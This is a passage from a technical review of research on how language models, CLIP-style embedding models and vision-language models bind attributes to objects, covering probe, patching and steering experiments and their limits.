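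The researchers call the task trivial for people but did not test any. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) argues that an earlier comparison using supposedly simple statements overestimated how well people do. The sentences about food and drinks are harder to follow than they look, especially for someone who can't reread them, so a human baseline would be useful.

### Does the unused slot explain the errors?

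Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that models fail on these sentences because they can't retrieve a second pairing from one token. In support of this, models did much better in the controls, where the text no longer put two pairings on the object. Patching tests also showed that a second entity's information was present at a token where the model could have used it to answer a direct question but didn't.

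But these two sets of results come from different tasks. The internal tests used lists of characters and traits, and the researchers report no patching or steering on the sentences about food and drinks. So nobody has shown that "food" contains both pairings in a model that answers wrongly. The model may have stored both and retrieved only one, or it may never have formed the second.

The success of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro doesn't settle the question either, because the study includes no internal tests of them. Bogdan and Lindsey describe three ways these models might succeed. They might represent "Alice prepares" as one combined vector and "Bob consumes" as another. Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs could support this, because the exact vector added to "food" seems to depend partly on the verb. The models might instead put each name-verb pair in its own slot. Or they might avoid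 the problem by storing one pairing at "food" and the other at the full stop.

A fourth possibility follows from Ravulapalli and Chadha's point that an earlier token can hold an address for something later. When a model reaches the first "prepares", the context has already established that Alice is the one preparing. The model could store this there with a marker for "first sentence", and do the same for Bob at "consumes". The hidden state at "food" would then need only the marker for "first sentence". To answer what Alice prepares, the model would find the matching verb, read its marker and look for the object with the same one. If this works, the sentences don't require two pairings at one token, and models that fail on them may not have learned the extra step.

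The construction is also less common than either control, which might explain some of the difference. To separate these explanations, researchers would need an open model that handles the sentences well. They could then swap the pairings at "food", at the full stop or at the verbs, and see which swap changes the answer.

No one seems to have published a rerun of the 400 prompts on later models. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest result, from tests of Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models on sentences about who did what to whom. Linear probes recovered each entity's role from the full hidden state almost perfectly. However, each sentence describes only one event, so the result doesn't show that the newer Qwen model can keep two events apart when they share an object.

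The failures may also matter less when a model can write out its reasoning. Bogdan and Lindsey note that reasoning models often restate such a sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." This is the separated version, which most models get right. The 400 prompts had already begun the answer, so the models could not restate the sentence first.

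## Image and text embeddings that match colours and shapes to the wrong objects

In the sentences about food and drinks, one word's hidden state had to hold two pairings. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has even less room for such pairings because it compresses a whole image into one vector and a whole caption into another. Given a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, it often scores the caption "a blue cube and a red sphere" about as highly as the correct one.

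CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder f and a text encoder q. Each turns its input into a vector called an *embedding*, which has 512 numbers in one common version. CLIP then scores the match by cosine similarity:

score = f(image) · q(caption) / (|f(image)| × |q(caption)|).

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Neither encoder receives the other's input, so any information about which colour goes with which shape has to be in both vectors before CLIP compares them. During *contrastive training*, the encoders learn to produce vectors that give an image a high score with its own caption and low scores with other captions.

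### Captions with exchanged attributes

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP on 28,748 photographs with two captions each, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose the right caption 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That score may overstate its ability to match attributes to objects, since a model could reject "the open cat" without using the picture. Two other models, BLIP and X-VLM, scored 88% and 87%.

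Standard tests had missed this failure because models had to find the right caption among thousands of unrelated ones. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in every caption, most models did only slightly worse on those tests. A model can evidently do well on them while ignoring word order and treating each caption as a *bag of words*.

Lewis and colleagues reported similar failures in 2024. Their test was harder in one respect because it also required the model to generalize to new combinations, according to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025). The weakness persists in newer models of this type. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, published in September 2026, compared accuracy on objects and relations tested together and separately. At the hardest level, SigLIP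 2 scored 9% together and 25% separately, while a CLIP variant called CE-CLIP scored higher together (34%) than separately (24%).

Contrastive training gives a model little reason to learn pairings. A wrong caption taken from another image usually mentions different things, so the model can reject it on the words alone. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, puts a number on this. Suppose that a share π of the wrong captions are exchanged versions of the right one, and a share π′ have the same words by coincidence. With one wrong caption per image and a standard loss, ignoring pairings altogether costs a model at most

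(π + π′) × ln 2,

plus a term that becomes tiny when the other captions are easy to reject. If one wrong caption in a thousand belongs to either group, the cost is at most about 0.0007. A model that guessed every time would have a loss of 0.69.

Lo also proves that some arrangement of vectors would get every pairing right, so comparing two vectors does not make binding impossible in general. A model with unlimited capacity that minimized the loss perfectly would find such an arrangement, but training that stops slightly short of the minimum may not.

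### Pairings that each encoder keeps

A wrong match could mean that an encoder lost the pairing of attribute and object, or that both encoders kept it in forms that cosine similarity can't compare. Koishigarina and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by training linear probes separately on the image vectors and the caption vectors. Using artificial scenes with two objects, they trained a probe for each kind of object, such as a cube, to predict its colour or other attribute.

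| Scenes | CLIP chooses the right caption | Image probe | Text probe | CLIP chooses the right caption after a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (coloured solids) | 58% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 53% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals) | 50% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

In PUG:SPAR, an animal's attribute depends on whether it is on the left or the right, so a probe might use position as a clue. The researchers made PUG:SPARE to remove this clue, and the probes still did well.

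A probe that detected both colours in a scene and guessed between them would be right about half the time, so 50% is a fairer baseline than the 12% expected from guessing among all eight possible colours. The researchers also trained new encoders to report only which attributes were present. Probes on these encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for text. The text encoder apparently kept many of the pairings although its training didn't reward them, so the image result (66% against CLIP's 96%) is the clearer evidence that CLIP records more than a list of attributes.

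In a second test, the images contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of them also contained one red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vector detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own matching of images to captions did no better than chance. The classifier's accuracy is not conclusive evidence of binding, because a vector that counted features precisely enough would reveal the red sphere without pairing colours with shapes. The scenes have equal numbers of red objects and cubes unless the red sphere is present, which adds one red object but no cube.

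CLIP's text encoder seems to pair attributes with nouns early. *TIE* (2026) found that attention between an attribute and a noun in the encoder's first layer distinguishes correct pairs from incorrect ones, while the similarity of their final vectors does not.

### How the comparison misses them

Algebra shows how CLIP can score 50% even when its image and caption vectors both contain the pairing of colours with objects. Take a picture and the same picture with its colours exchanged, and scale all vectors to length 1. If c is the average of the two image vectors and p is half the difference between them, the original picture's vector is c + p and the exchanged picture's is c − p. Similarly, write the two caption vectors as d + r and d − r. Everything that distinguishes the two pairings is in p for images and in r for captions.

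The right caption's lead over the wrong one is

original picture: 2(p · r + c · r)

exchanged picture: 2(p · r − c · r).

The term c · r favours the same caption for both pictures, so it helps with one picture and hurts equally with the other. CLIP gets both pictures right only if p · r is larger than |c · r|. If p and r are at right angles, p · r is zero and CLIP chooses the same caption for both pictures, which gives an accuracy of 50%. A probe trained on image vectors alone can still find p, and one trained on caption vectors can find r.

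Koishigarina and colleagues found evidence of such a mismatch. The cosine similarity between the weights of the image probes and those of the text probes was only 0.09–0.20. They then learned a single matrix A and multiplied every caption vector by it, leaving both encoders unchanged. This replaces p · r with p · Ar, so A can align the text's pairing information more closely with the image's. The similarity of the probe weights rose to 0.65–0.78, and the last column of the table shows the effect on matching.

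The matrix has about 590,000 adjustable numbers, while CLEVR has only 24 combinations of colour and shape, so the matrix could in principle learn a separate translation for each combination rather than a general rule. The results on photographs are a better guide to how far the correction generalizes, and they are more modest. A matrix trained on ordinary photographs and captions raised accuracy from 62% to 74% on captions with exchanged parts from the SugarCrepe benchmark. Retraining all of CLIP with exchanged captions gave 75%. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects.

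The text encoder limits what any correction on the image side could achieve. The right caption's score can't exceed the wrong caption's by more than the distance between the two caption vectors, which is twice the length of r. Lo measured this distance for 14 models and averaged it for each type of wrong caption in SugarCrepe. These averages had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy. Exchanged captions were the closest to the right captions and the hardest for the models. Because the correlation is over averages for a few caption types, it doesn't mean that distance predicts the answer to each question.

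### Scenes as sums of objects

The probes show that CLIP's vectors contain pairings but don't show how the vectors encode them. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) start by defining what a model has to get right. They call a value such as "red" or "cube" a *concept* and a combination such as "red cube" an *object*.

- A model has *concept recognition* if, for every scene, each concept that is present scores higher than every concept of the same type that is absent.
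- It has *object recognition* if each object that is present scores higher than every object that is absent.

Binding requires both concept recognition and object recognition. For an image of a red cube and a blue sphere, concept recognition only requires red and blue to score higher than the other colours, and cube and sphere to score higher than cylinder. Object recognition also requires "red cube" to score higher than "blue cube". The scores can come from CLIP's own image-text matching or from a probe.

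The researchers then tested whether the vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object:

f(scene) ≈ u(object 1) + u(object 2).

They estimated the vector for "red cube" by averaging over all scenes that contain a red cube. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation among scene vectors that the sums reproduce. For captions, R² was 0.90, or 0.92 with separate averages for objects mentioned first and objects mentioned second. For images of PUG:SPARE scenes, it was 0.75, or 0.84 with separate averages for the two positions.

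Each object vector might in turn be the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. But if that were exactly true, the scene vector could not contain the pairing. To see why, add a term w for whatever the sum of concepts leaves out:

u(red cube) = red + cube + w(red, cube).

The two scenes are then

red cube, blue sphere: red + cube + blue + sphere + w(red, cube) + w(blue, sphere)

blue cube, red sphere: red + cube + blue + sphere + w(blue, cube) + w(red, sphere).

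The first four terms are the same in both. If every w were zero, the two scenes would have identical vectors, like the sums of colours and shapes in the opening example. So the pairing has to be in w, which statisticians call an *interaction term*. The difference between these two lines, before scaling to length 1, is 2p in the algebra above.

The interaction term accounts for a fairly small part of the vectors. With separate averages for each position, sums of concepts alone gave an R² of 0.84 for captions and 0.71 for images, compared with 0.92 and 0.84 for sums of objects. Describing CLIP's vectors as a bag of concepts therefore seems quite accurate, but it leaves out the interaction term, which binding depends on.

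Uselis and colleagues checked what each part does by subtracting it and training new linear probes on the remainder.

| Part subtracted | Concepts, text | Objects, text | Concepts, images | Objects, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Concept vectors | 6% | 99% | 5% | 85% |
| Object vectors | 5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

Subtracting the vectors of randomly chosen concepts or objects did much less damage. In the second row, a linear probe can't detect "red" even though each red object is still recognizable. The interaction terms for red things average out to zero across shapes, since anything they had in common would already be part of the vector for "red". This leaves no single direction that stands for "red".

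Some of this structure exists before CLIP is trained. In untrained networks with the same design, R² reached 0.69 for captions and 0.53 for images, and linear probes recognized the objects in 60% and 71% of scenes. The trained model's high scores are therefore partly due to the network's design and the regularity of the scenes.

### Replacing one object in a vector

If a scene vector is a sum of object vectors, arithmetic should be able to change the scene. The researchers took the vector for a scene, subtracted the vector for one object and added the vector for another:

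edited vector = f(scene) − u(red cube) + u(blue cube).

They then checked whether the nearest real scene vector belonged to the intended scene. For CLEVR images it almost always did when the two objects had different colours and different shapes. It did in 97% of cases even when the object vectors came from pictures of a single object.

The method worked much less well when the objects shared a colour or shape. The nearest scene was then the right one in only 38% of cases, or 8% with vectors from single-object pictures. With a larger version of CLIP and object vectors averaged over scenes, the figure was 10%. The researchers suggest that objects with a shared feature overlap in the vector, which makes it hard to remove one without disturbing the other. The sum of object vectors therefore approximates simple scenes well, but not scenes where features overlap.

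The editing test also compares image vectors only with other image vectors, and caption vectors only with other caption vectors. It shows that the object parts behave predictably within one encoder, but not that CLIP uses them when it matches an image to a caption.

### A rule that both encoders could share

For an image of a red cube to match its caption, the image and text encoders need compatible interaction terms for "red cube". They could learn a separate term for every combination in the training data, but if these terms are arbitrary, the two encoders' terms for a new combination may not be compatible. A simple rule that computes the term from the colour and the shape would let both encoders extend to new combinations in the same way.

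To test whether CLIP follows such a rule, Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of each object's colour and shape. They left some objects out of the training data, then tested the networks on scenes containing only those objects. The predicted vectors had the right colours and shapes almost every time but rarely combined them into the right objects.

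| Vectors to predict | Concepts recognized | Objects recognized |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP, images | 97% | 17% |
| DINOv2, images | 100% | 10% |

These are the best results across many network sizes and amounts of training data. Two other prediction methods did no better. The researchers conclude that CLIP's rule for combining concepts is so complex that it amounts to memorizing objects, which "may explain" why the encoders don't agree.

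The first half of this claim has stronger evidence than the second. No experiment simplified CLIP's rule and checked whether its matching improved. The image sets also contain only 24 or 96 kinds of object, so the prediction networks had few examples of how colours and shapes interact and might have failed to learn a regular but subtle rule.

The researchers did show that two encoders can learn a simple rule. They trained pairs of transformers from scratch on artificial scenes, again leaving out some of the possible objects, and tested them on scenes containing only those objects. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half before they reliably recognized new ones. With 125,000 possible objects, performance jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training rose from 30% to 40%.

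In the models that generalized, the vectors fitted a multiplicative rule. Suppose an object's interaction term is its colour vector multiplied by its shape vector, number by number, with red = (1, −1), blue = (1, 1), cube = (1, 1) and sphere = (1, −1). A red cube and a blue sphere give (1, −1) + (1, −1) = (2, −2), while a blue cube and a red sphere give (1, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 2). A model that has learned "red" from red spheres and "cube" from blue cubes can calculate the term for a red cube without having seen one.

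The version that fitted best multiplied the features of both objects. It used separate vectors for the first and second object; without them, the product would be the same for both pairings. Across about 500 models, those that did better on new objects also fitted this rule better. Encoders that processed simple images of coloured squares with coloured borders gave similar results. When fitted to CLIP and DINOv2, the same rule predicted concepts but almost no objects.

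So the design of these models doesn't prevent binding. But the new models differed from CLIP in their training as well as their data. Their text encoder received single concepts or single objects instead of captions for whole scenes, and the wrong answers in training deliberately included objects with swapped attributes. Lo's calculation shows that CLIP's training rarely includes such wrong answers. The experiments don't separate the effect of these wrong answers from the effect of seeing enough combinations.

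### Nearly perfect probes and less than half the information

Huang and colleagues found that an image's summary vector contains less than half of the information about its objects, whereas probes in other work are right 95% of the time. These results seem to conflict mostly because the studies measured different things.

| | Koishigarina and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | CLIP | DINOv2-Large |
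| Objects in each scene | 2 | 18 |
| Information needed for the pairings, once the features are known | About 1 bit | 32.9 bits |
| Measure | Share of right answers | Share of information recovered |
| Result for images | 95–99% with linear probes | 42% with the best probe |

The number of objects matters most. If you know that a scene contains a cube and a sphere, one red and one blue, you need only one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, to match the colours to the shapes. Huang and colleagues' scenes contain 18 objects in six colours and six shapes, and matching them takes 33 bits. Their best probe recovered 13.9 bits, far more than a scene with two objects needs.

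The gap looks larger when measured by information than by accuracy. The summary vector contained 48.5% of the information about which objects were present, including information about their features. Yet the same probe was about 90% accurate at detecting whether a particular combination was in the picture. Its accuracy was this high because most combinations are absent, so always answering "absent" would be right 72% of the time. Similarly, a probe that chooses correctly between two equally likely pairings 96% of the time, with errors equally common both ways, provides only 0.76 bits of the required one bit.

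The choice of network matters less. In another test, with up to seven colours and seven shapes, Huang and colleagues gave their probes the summary vector and the average of the patch vectors. The probes recovered 48% of the pairing information from CLIP, 42% from DINOv2-Large, and 56% from a version of CLIP that takes larger images.

Both studies found that crowding makes pairings harder to recover. The accuracy of Koishigarina and colleagues' image probes fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, while their text probes stayed above 80%. In Huang and colleagues' tests of CLIP, the share of information recovered fell as they added colours and shapes. Some loss is inevitable if the vector is a sum. Lo shows that if a scene vector is the sum of k unrelated object vectors, scaled to length 1, swapping two objects' attributes lowers the match score by 2/k, so the drop shrinks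 from 1 with two objects to 0.11 with 18.

Linear probes were nearly perfect on two objects, but on 18 they missed almost all of the pairing information that quadratic probes found. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that linear probes are not enough to study binding. Their quadratic probes also reveal some structure in the vector. An ordinary quadratic probe has separate weights for each of the 64 combinations of colour and shape. In a second version, the detector for "red square" shares its weights for red with the detector for "red circle", and its weights for square with the detector for "blue square". This version had a sixth as many weights and still recovered 15.5 bits about the objects, compared with 17.9 for the ordinary version.

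This regularity is hard to reconcile with the claim that such networks practically memorize each object, but the two studies asked different questions. Huang and colleagues multiplied numbers in a finished vector to read objects from it, using probes trained on all the combinations. Uselis and colleagues tried to predict the vector from the concepts, for combinations they had left out. Testing the shared-weight probe on combinations missing from its training would show whether the regularity extends to new objects.

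### Looking before averaging

Both encoders may lose some information about which colour belongs to which shape when they summarize an image's patches into a single vector. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) tested this in SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Each picture contained one small target, such as a red triangle, among 10 to 50 other shapes. Some of these had the target's colour and others had its shape, so a probe had to find the right combination.

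The researchers made a second version of each picture by swapping the target's colour or shape with another object's, and counted a success only when the probe identified the target in both versions. Probes on SigLIP's summary vector, or on the average of its patches, succeeded at most 3.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% for guessing. When the probe could learn which patches to emphasize before averaging them, its success rate rose to 93.5%. SigLIP itself was unchanged, so the information needed to identify the target must have been in the patches.

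The loss follows from averaging the patches. If changing the target affects M of the N patches, the average moves by only M/N as much as those patches do. Here the target covered roughly a thousandth of the picture, and every change to the other objects also moved the average. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that irrelevant changes moved the summary vectors 7 to 15 times as much as changes to the target.

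The advantage was smaller on photographs, where the researchers asked about the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the animal above and the animal below. A probe that used the question to select patches got both colours right in 17% of cases, compared with about 4% for the summary vectors. Even when the researchers gave the probe the object's location, it got both right only 33% of the time, so finding the right object was not the only difficulty.

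## Vision-language models that mix up objects in a scene

In most *vision-language models*, such as chatbots that describe pictures, an image encoder produces a vector for each patch of the picture, rather than one vector for the whole image as CLIP does. A language model then processes these vectors together with the words of the question. When it needs the colour of a red square, it can use the vectors for the patches that show the square. It still makes mistakes, especially when objects in the picture share colours or shapes.

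### More errors when objects share features

Campbell and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with tests adapted from psychology. They showed four models (GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) pictures with 4 to 50 distracting shapes and asked whether a target was present. When the target was a green circle among red circles, the models were always right, however many circles there were. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. In this harder version, the picture contains green letters and Ls even when the target is absent, so the model has to detect the combination.

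The models also counted accurately up to about five objects and did much worse with six or more. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between objects that share features. The counting results are weaker evidence of misbinding than the search results. When every object is a red square, a model can't pair a colour with the wrong shape, so its errors may just come from trouble telling the squares apart.

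The researchers measured the risk of misbinding directly by counting *feature triplets*, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. Their example is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that joins these features wrongly may report a yellow X. This would be an illusory conjunction like the ones people report after seeing a display very briefly.

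The number of triplets can grow quickly. Suppose a picture contains every combination of c colours and s shapes exactly once. Each object then shares its colour with s − 1 others and its shape with c − 1 others, so the picture contains

c × s × (c − 1) × (s − 1)

triplets. With three colours and three shapes, nine objects form 36 triplets. Nine objects that each have their own colour and shape form none.

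The researchers asked the models to list every object in pictures with 8 to 15 objects, and scored each list by the number of edits needed to correct it. Lists for pictures with more triplets contained more errors. The study plots this relationship as curves and gives no single figure for its size. The models did worse when false combinations were likely, but the score counts every kind of error, so it can't show how many of the errors were false combinations.

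Another experiment gives effect sizes. Models saw three pairs of shapes, either in one picture or in three separate ones, and had to choose which of two pairs was related in the same way as the third, for example by having the same shape but different colours. With separate pictures, GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 91% to 99% on the puzzle and from 85% to 100% when it had to name all the colours and shapes. GPT-4o improved from 86% to 94% at naming a single feature. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved every puzzle either way, while Gemini Ultra 1.5 improved only from 56% to 60%. Separating the pairs leaves fewer objects in each picture to confuse, but it might also make each shape easier to see.

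Campbell and colleagues argue that this interference suggests the models use the same feature for "red" in both red squares and red circles, instead of an unrelated feature for each combination. Training that removed the interference by giving every combination its own feature could therefore make a model worse at handling combinations it has never seen.

### Finding an object by its place

Outside researchers could see only the answers of most models in those tests. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied the activations of an open model, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B. They gave it a picture of several coloured shapes and an unfinished caption that described all but one of them. If the picture contained a red square and a blue circle, the caption might be "This is an image with a red square and a", and the model had to complete it with "blue circle".

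At the last word of the caption, the hidden states in layers 19 and 20 clustered by the missing object's location, while those in layers 23 to 27 clustered by its colour and shape. This suggested that the model first computes the missing object's location and then retrieves the features found there.

To test this, the researchers patched the outputs of individual attention heads from one picture's run into another's. They measured the effect of each patch as

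effect = (new − old, after patching) − (new − old, before patching),

where "new" is the model's score for the answer that the patch should produce and "old" is its score for the original answer.

Suppose the red square is on the left and the blue circle on the right. The researchers swapped the two objects in a second picture and kept the same caption. The missing object is still the blue circle, but it is now on the left. If a head's output encodes "left", copying it into the run on the original picture should direct the model to the red square, and the model should answer "red". If the output already encodes "blue", the answer should stay the same. The heads that redirected the model were mainly in layers 18 to 21. The researchers call them *position-ID heads* because they compute an index for the object's place, the *position ID*, that doesn't depend on the object's features. Position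 IDs play a similar role to the binding IDs that language models use in text.

For the next stage, the researchers kept the places the same and replaced the blue circle with an object of another colour. If a head retrieves features, copying its output from this picture should change the answer to the new colour. The heads that did this, the *feature-retrieval heads*, were mainly in layers 21 to 27. When the model was about to describe an object, these heads attended mostly to the patches that showed it.

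If these heads find an object by matching position IDs in the patches' keys, exchanging the IDs of two objects should make the model retrieve the wrong object's colour. Assouel and her co-authors tested this on pictures of four objects in a 2×2 grid, each with its own colour and shape, and asked the model for the colour of one shape. To exchange two IDs, they averaged the difference between the keys at two grid positions over many pictures, then added it at one position and subtracted it at the other, as Feng and Steinhardt had done with binding IDs. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's colour in 93–99% of cases, depending on the pair of positions. The exchange worked far less well in earlier layers, or in all layers at once.

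This is strong evidence that the model uses position IDs, because the edit caused one specific misbinding.

### The same mechanism in seven models

*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the study, extended the work to seven open models from the Qwen and LLaVA families, with up to 32 billion parameters. It also describes in more detail an earlier stage, in which some heads find the patches that match the red square mentioned in the caption and retrieve their position ID. The model can then identify the object missing from the caption. In Qwen2-VL, the heads that retrieve IDs were mainly in layers 12 to 16, those that select the missing object's ID in layers 18 and 19, and those that retrieve features in layers 20 to 27.

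A position ID can reflect an object's place within a group of objects rather than a fixed point in the picture. The researchers placed groups of four objects in different corners of a 3×3 grid, so that the centre square always contained an object but that object's place within the group changed. In the Qwen models, the hidden states depended more on the object's place within the group than on its place in the picture. The difference was less clear in the LLaVA models.

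The mechanism also worked in more realistic scenes. The researchers used computer-generated pictures of two coloured animals, such as a dolphin and a camel on a beach, and changed the position ID to see whether the model would name the other animal's colour. All seven models did so more than 79% of the time, whichever of the three sets of heads the researchers edited. These figures use the best settings from a search over edit strength and the number of heads, so they may overstate how well one fixed setting would work.

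Qwen2.5-VL-32B may use the same heads to count. Its accuracy on a counting task fell to zero when the researchers switched off the 250 highest-scoring of its 2,560 heads, but it still scored close to 70% when they switched off the 500 lowest-scoring ones.

### Can position IDs explain ordinary errors?

All of those edits deliberately caused errors. To study errors that models make without such edits, both versions of the study compared two kinds of picture. In one, objects shared features, and a nine-object picture contained every combination of three colours and three shapes. In the other, objects were more distinct, and no two of the nine had the same colour or shape.

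The researchers measured how closely similarities between hidden states matched the distances between objects' positions. The match was weaker when objects shared features, both at the words for objects already in the caption and at the end of the caption, where the model selects the missing object. A plausible reason is that "red square" also partly matches the red circle and the blue square, so the model retrieves a mixture of positions. Assouel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the exact source of the interference was still unclear.

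They then tried to repair the position information in Qwen2-VL-7B. For each grid position, they averaged the hidden states at layer 18 over pictures with more distinct objects where the missing object was in that position. They put this average into runs on pictures whose objects shared features. In the 2026 version, Assouel and colleagues did something similar in four other models, but replaced only the outputs of the heads that select the missing object's ID. The last column of the table shows what share of the accuracy gap between the two kinds of picture the repair closed.

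| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, after repair | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 9 objects | 99% | 89% | 94% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 objects | 79% | 59% | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91% | 69% | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90% | 51% | 62% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75% | 41% | 52% | 31% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70% | 28% | 32% | 11% |

These results are the best evidence so far linking ordinary errors in vision-language models to a mechanism. With a better signal for the right place, the model could often retrieve the right colour and shape. The patches must therefore have already contained those features, and the model had failed to direct its retrieval to them.

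But the researchers had to know where the missing object was to choose the average for that place, so the repair in effect gave the model the location of the answer. This would help with any error that left the model with the wrong place, whether it had matched the caption to the wrong patches, lost the information about which objects the caption mentioned, or selected the wrong object from those remaining. The experiment shows that many errors had arisen by that stage, but not how they arose.

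Some of the errors left after the repair may come from the feature-retrieval stage, and others from imprecise averages. Assouel and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5-7B improved least because its position information was poor even when the objects were distinct. They claim in their abstract that binding errors "can be traced directly to failures in these mechanisms", which is too strong because the repair closed between 11% and 55% of the gap.

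Some of these mistakes may also not be misbindings. When a picture contains every combination of its colours and shapes, any wrong combination also describes another object in the picture. If the model answers "red circle" instead of "blue circle", it may have paired the wrong colour with the circle, or correctly described a red circle that the caption had already mentioned. The accuracy figures can't distinguish the two. Comparing the position information between correct and incorrect answers to the same kind of picture would also tie that information more closely to the errors than comparing two kinds of picture does.

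### Similar vectors and misdirected attention

If shared features cause the interference, objects with a feature in common should have similar vectors. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, tested this with pictures of single objects in four colours and four shapes. They compared the similarities between the objects' vectors with two idealized patterns. In the first, objects that share a feature, such as a red L and a red T, are partly similar. In the second, every combination has its own representation, so a red L is no more similar to a red T than to a blue H. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the correlation was 0.93 with the first pattern and 0.63 with the second. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B also fitted the first pattern better, though Gemma's correlations were closer together (0.62 and 0.46).

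Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, compared these similarities with the mistakes made by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Gemma 3 12B. For each of 36 combinations of colour and shape, they computed a vector v by averaging the vectors of the relevant patches over many single-object pictures and subtracting the overall average.

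To check that the models use these vectors, they steered a picture's patch vectors from one kind of object, A, to another, B. With v_A and v_B scaled to length 1, they replaced each patch vector h with

h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B.

Steering removes whatever the patch contains along the direction for A and adds the same amount along the direction for B. The researchers counted it as successful only if the model reported B, stopped reporting A and still reported a third object correctly. Steering worked in 78% of cases in Qwen, 75% in Gemma and 36% in InternVL. Directions from ordinary probes trained to detect the same objects worked in only 0–2% of cases.

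The researchers then asked the models to find a particular object, such as a purple heart, in pictures with 2 to 40 shapes. For each picture, they calculated how similar the target's vector was to that of the most similar distractor. They grouped the pictures by this similarity and compared accuracy across the groups.

| | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with accuracy, target present | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.97 |
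| Correlation with accuracy, target absent | −0.83 | −0.88 | −0.69 |

When a distractor was very similar to the target, the models more often missed a target that was there and more often reported one that wasn't. A false report of a purple heart in a picture of purple stars and blue hearts has the form of an illusory conjunction.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, partly because grouping the pictures averages away most of the variation between them. Pictures with more shapes are also more likely to contain a close match for the target, so crowding may cause some of the effect. The researchers also found that the similarity of two vectors depends mainly on whether the objects share a colour or a shape, so the vectors may add little to the observation that models do worse when objects share features. Savietto and colleagues acknowledge that they described the representations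 without tracing how the models compute with them.

A different task gives better evidence that the vectors add something. The models had to choose which of 4 to 12 labelled colours was closest to a given colour. Similarity between colour vectors predicted the models' confidence with correlations of 0.78–0.84, compared with 0.60–0.66 for distance on a standard colour wheel. But vector similarity was hardly better than colour-wheel distance at predicting which colour they chose, and the task tests telling similar colours apart more than pairing colours with objects.

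Haputhanthri and colleagues examined how similar vectors affect attention. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures with one target and 49 distractors. About a third of the distractors had the target's colour, a third had its shape and a third had neither. The model directed most of its attention to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

They conclude that this interference causes binding errors, but they average their measurements over pictures and don't compare correct answers with wrong ones. Attention to similar distractors may also be a sensible way to search, since someone looking for a green L would check the green letters and the Ls first. To show that this attention causes the errors, researchers would have to move it away from the distractors without retraining the model and see whether the errors disappear.

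### Pointing to one object at a time

People avoid illusory conjunctions by attending to objects one at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether a model could do something similar by writing each object's coordinates before answering. They started with Molmo-7B, which its developers had already trained to point in this way. As the model wrote each object's coordinates, its attention in the middle layers focused on that object. Replacing one object's attention pattern with another's changed the coordinates the model wrote, and the effect was strongest in layer 19.

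The model also seemed to keep track of which objects it had counted. When the researchers made it attend to a later object too early, it continued from there and skipped the objects in between. When they made it attend to an earlier object again, it didn't restart the count from there.

They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual search and counting, some to answer directly and others to first list each object's coordinates, shape and colour. In the search task, the training pictures contained at most one target. Both kinds of model learned to find a single target almost perfectly, even for combinations of colour and shape that had never been targets in training. But only the models that listed the objects first still did well when the picture contained several targets. More targets should make the search easier, so the direct models had probably learned a shortcut that depended on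 there being just one.

In the counting task, the researchers trained the models on pictures with up to 10 objects and tested them on pictures with 11 to 15. The pointing models generalized well, but the direct models' accuracy fell to zero on the larger numbers. Part of this difference may have little to do with binding, because the direct models never had to output a number above 10 in training. The pointing models number each object in their list and can copy the last number.

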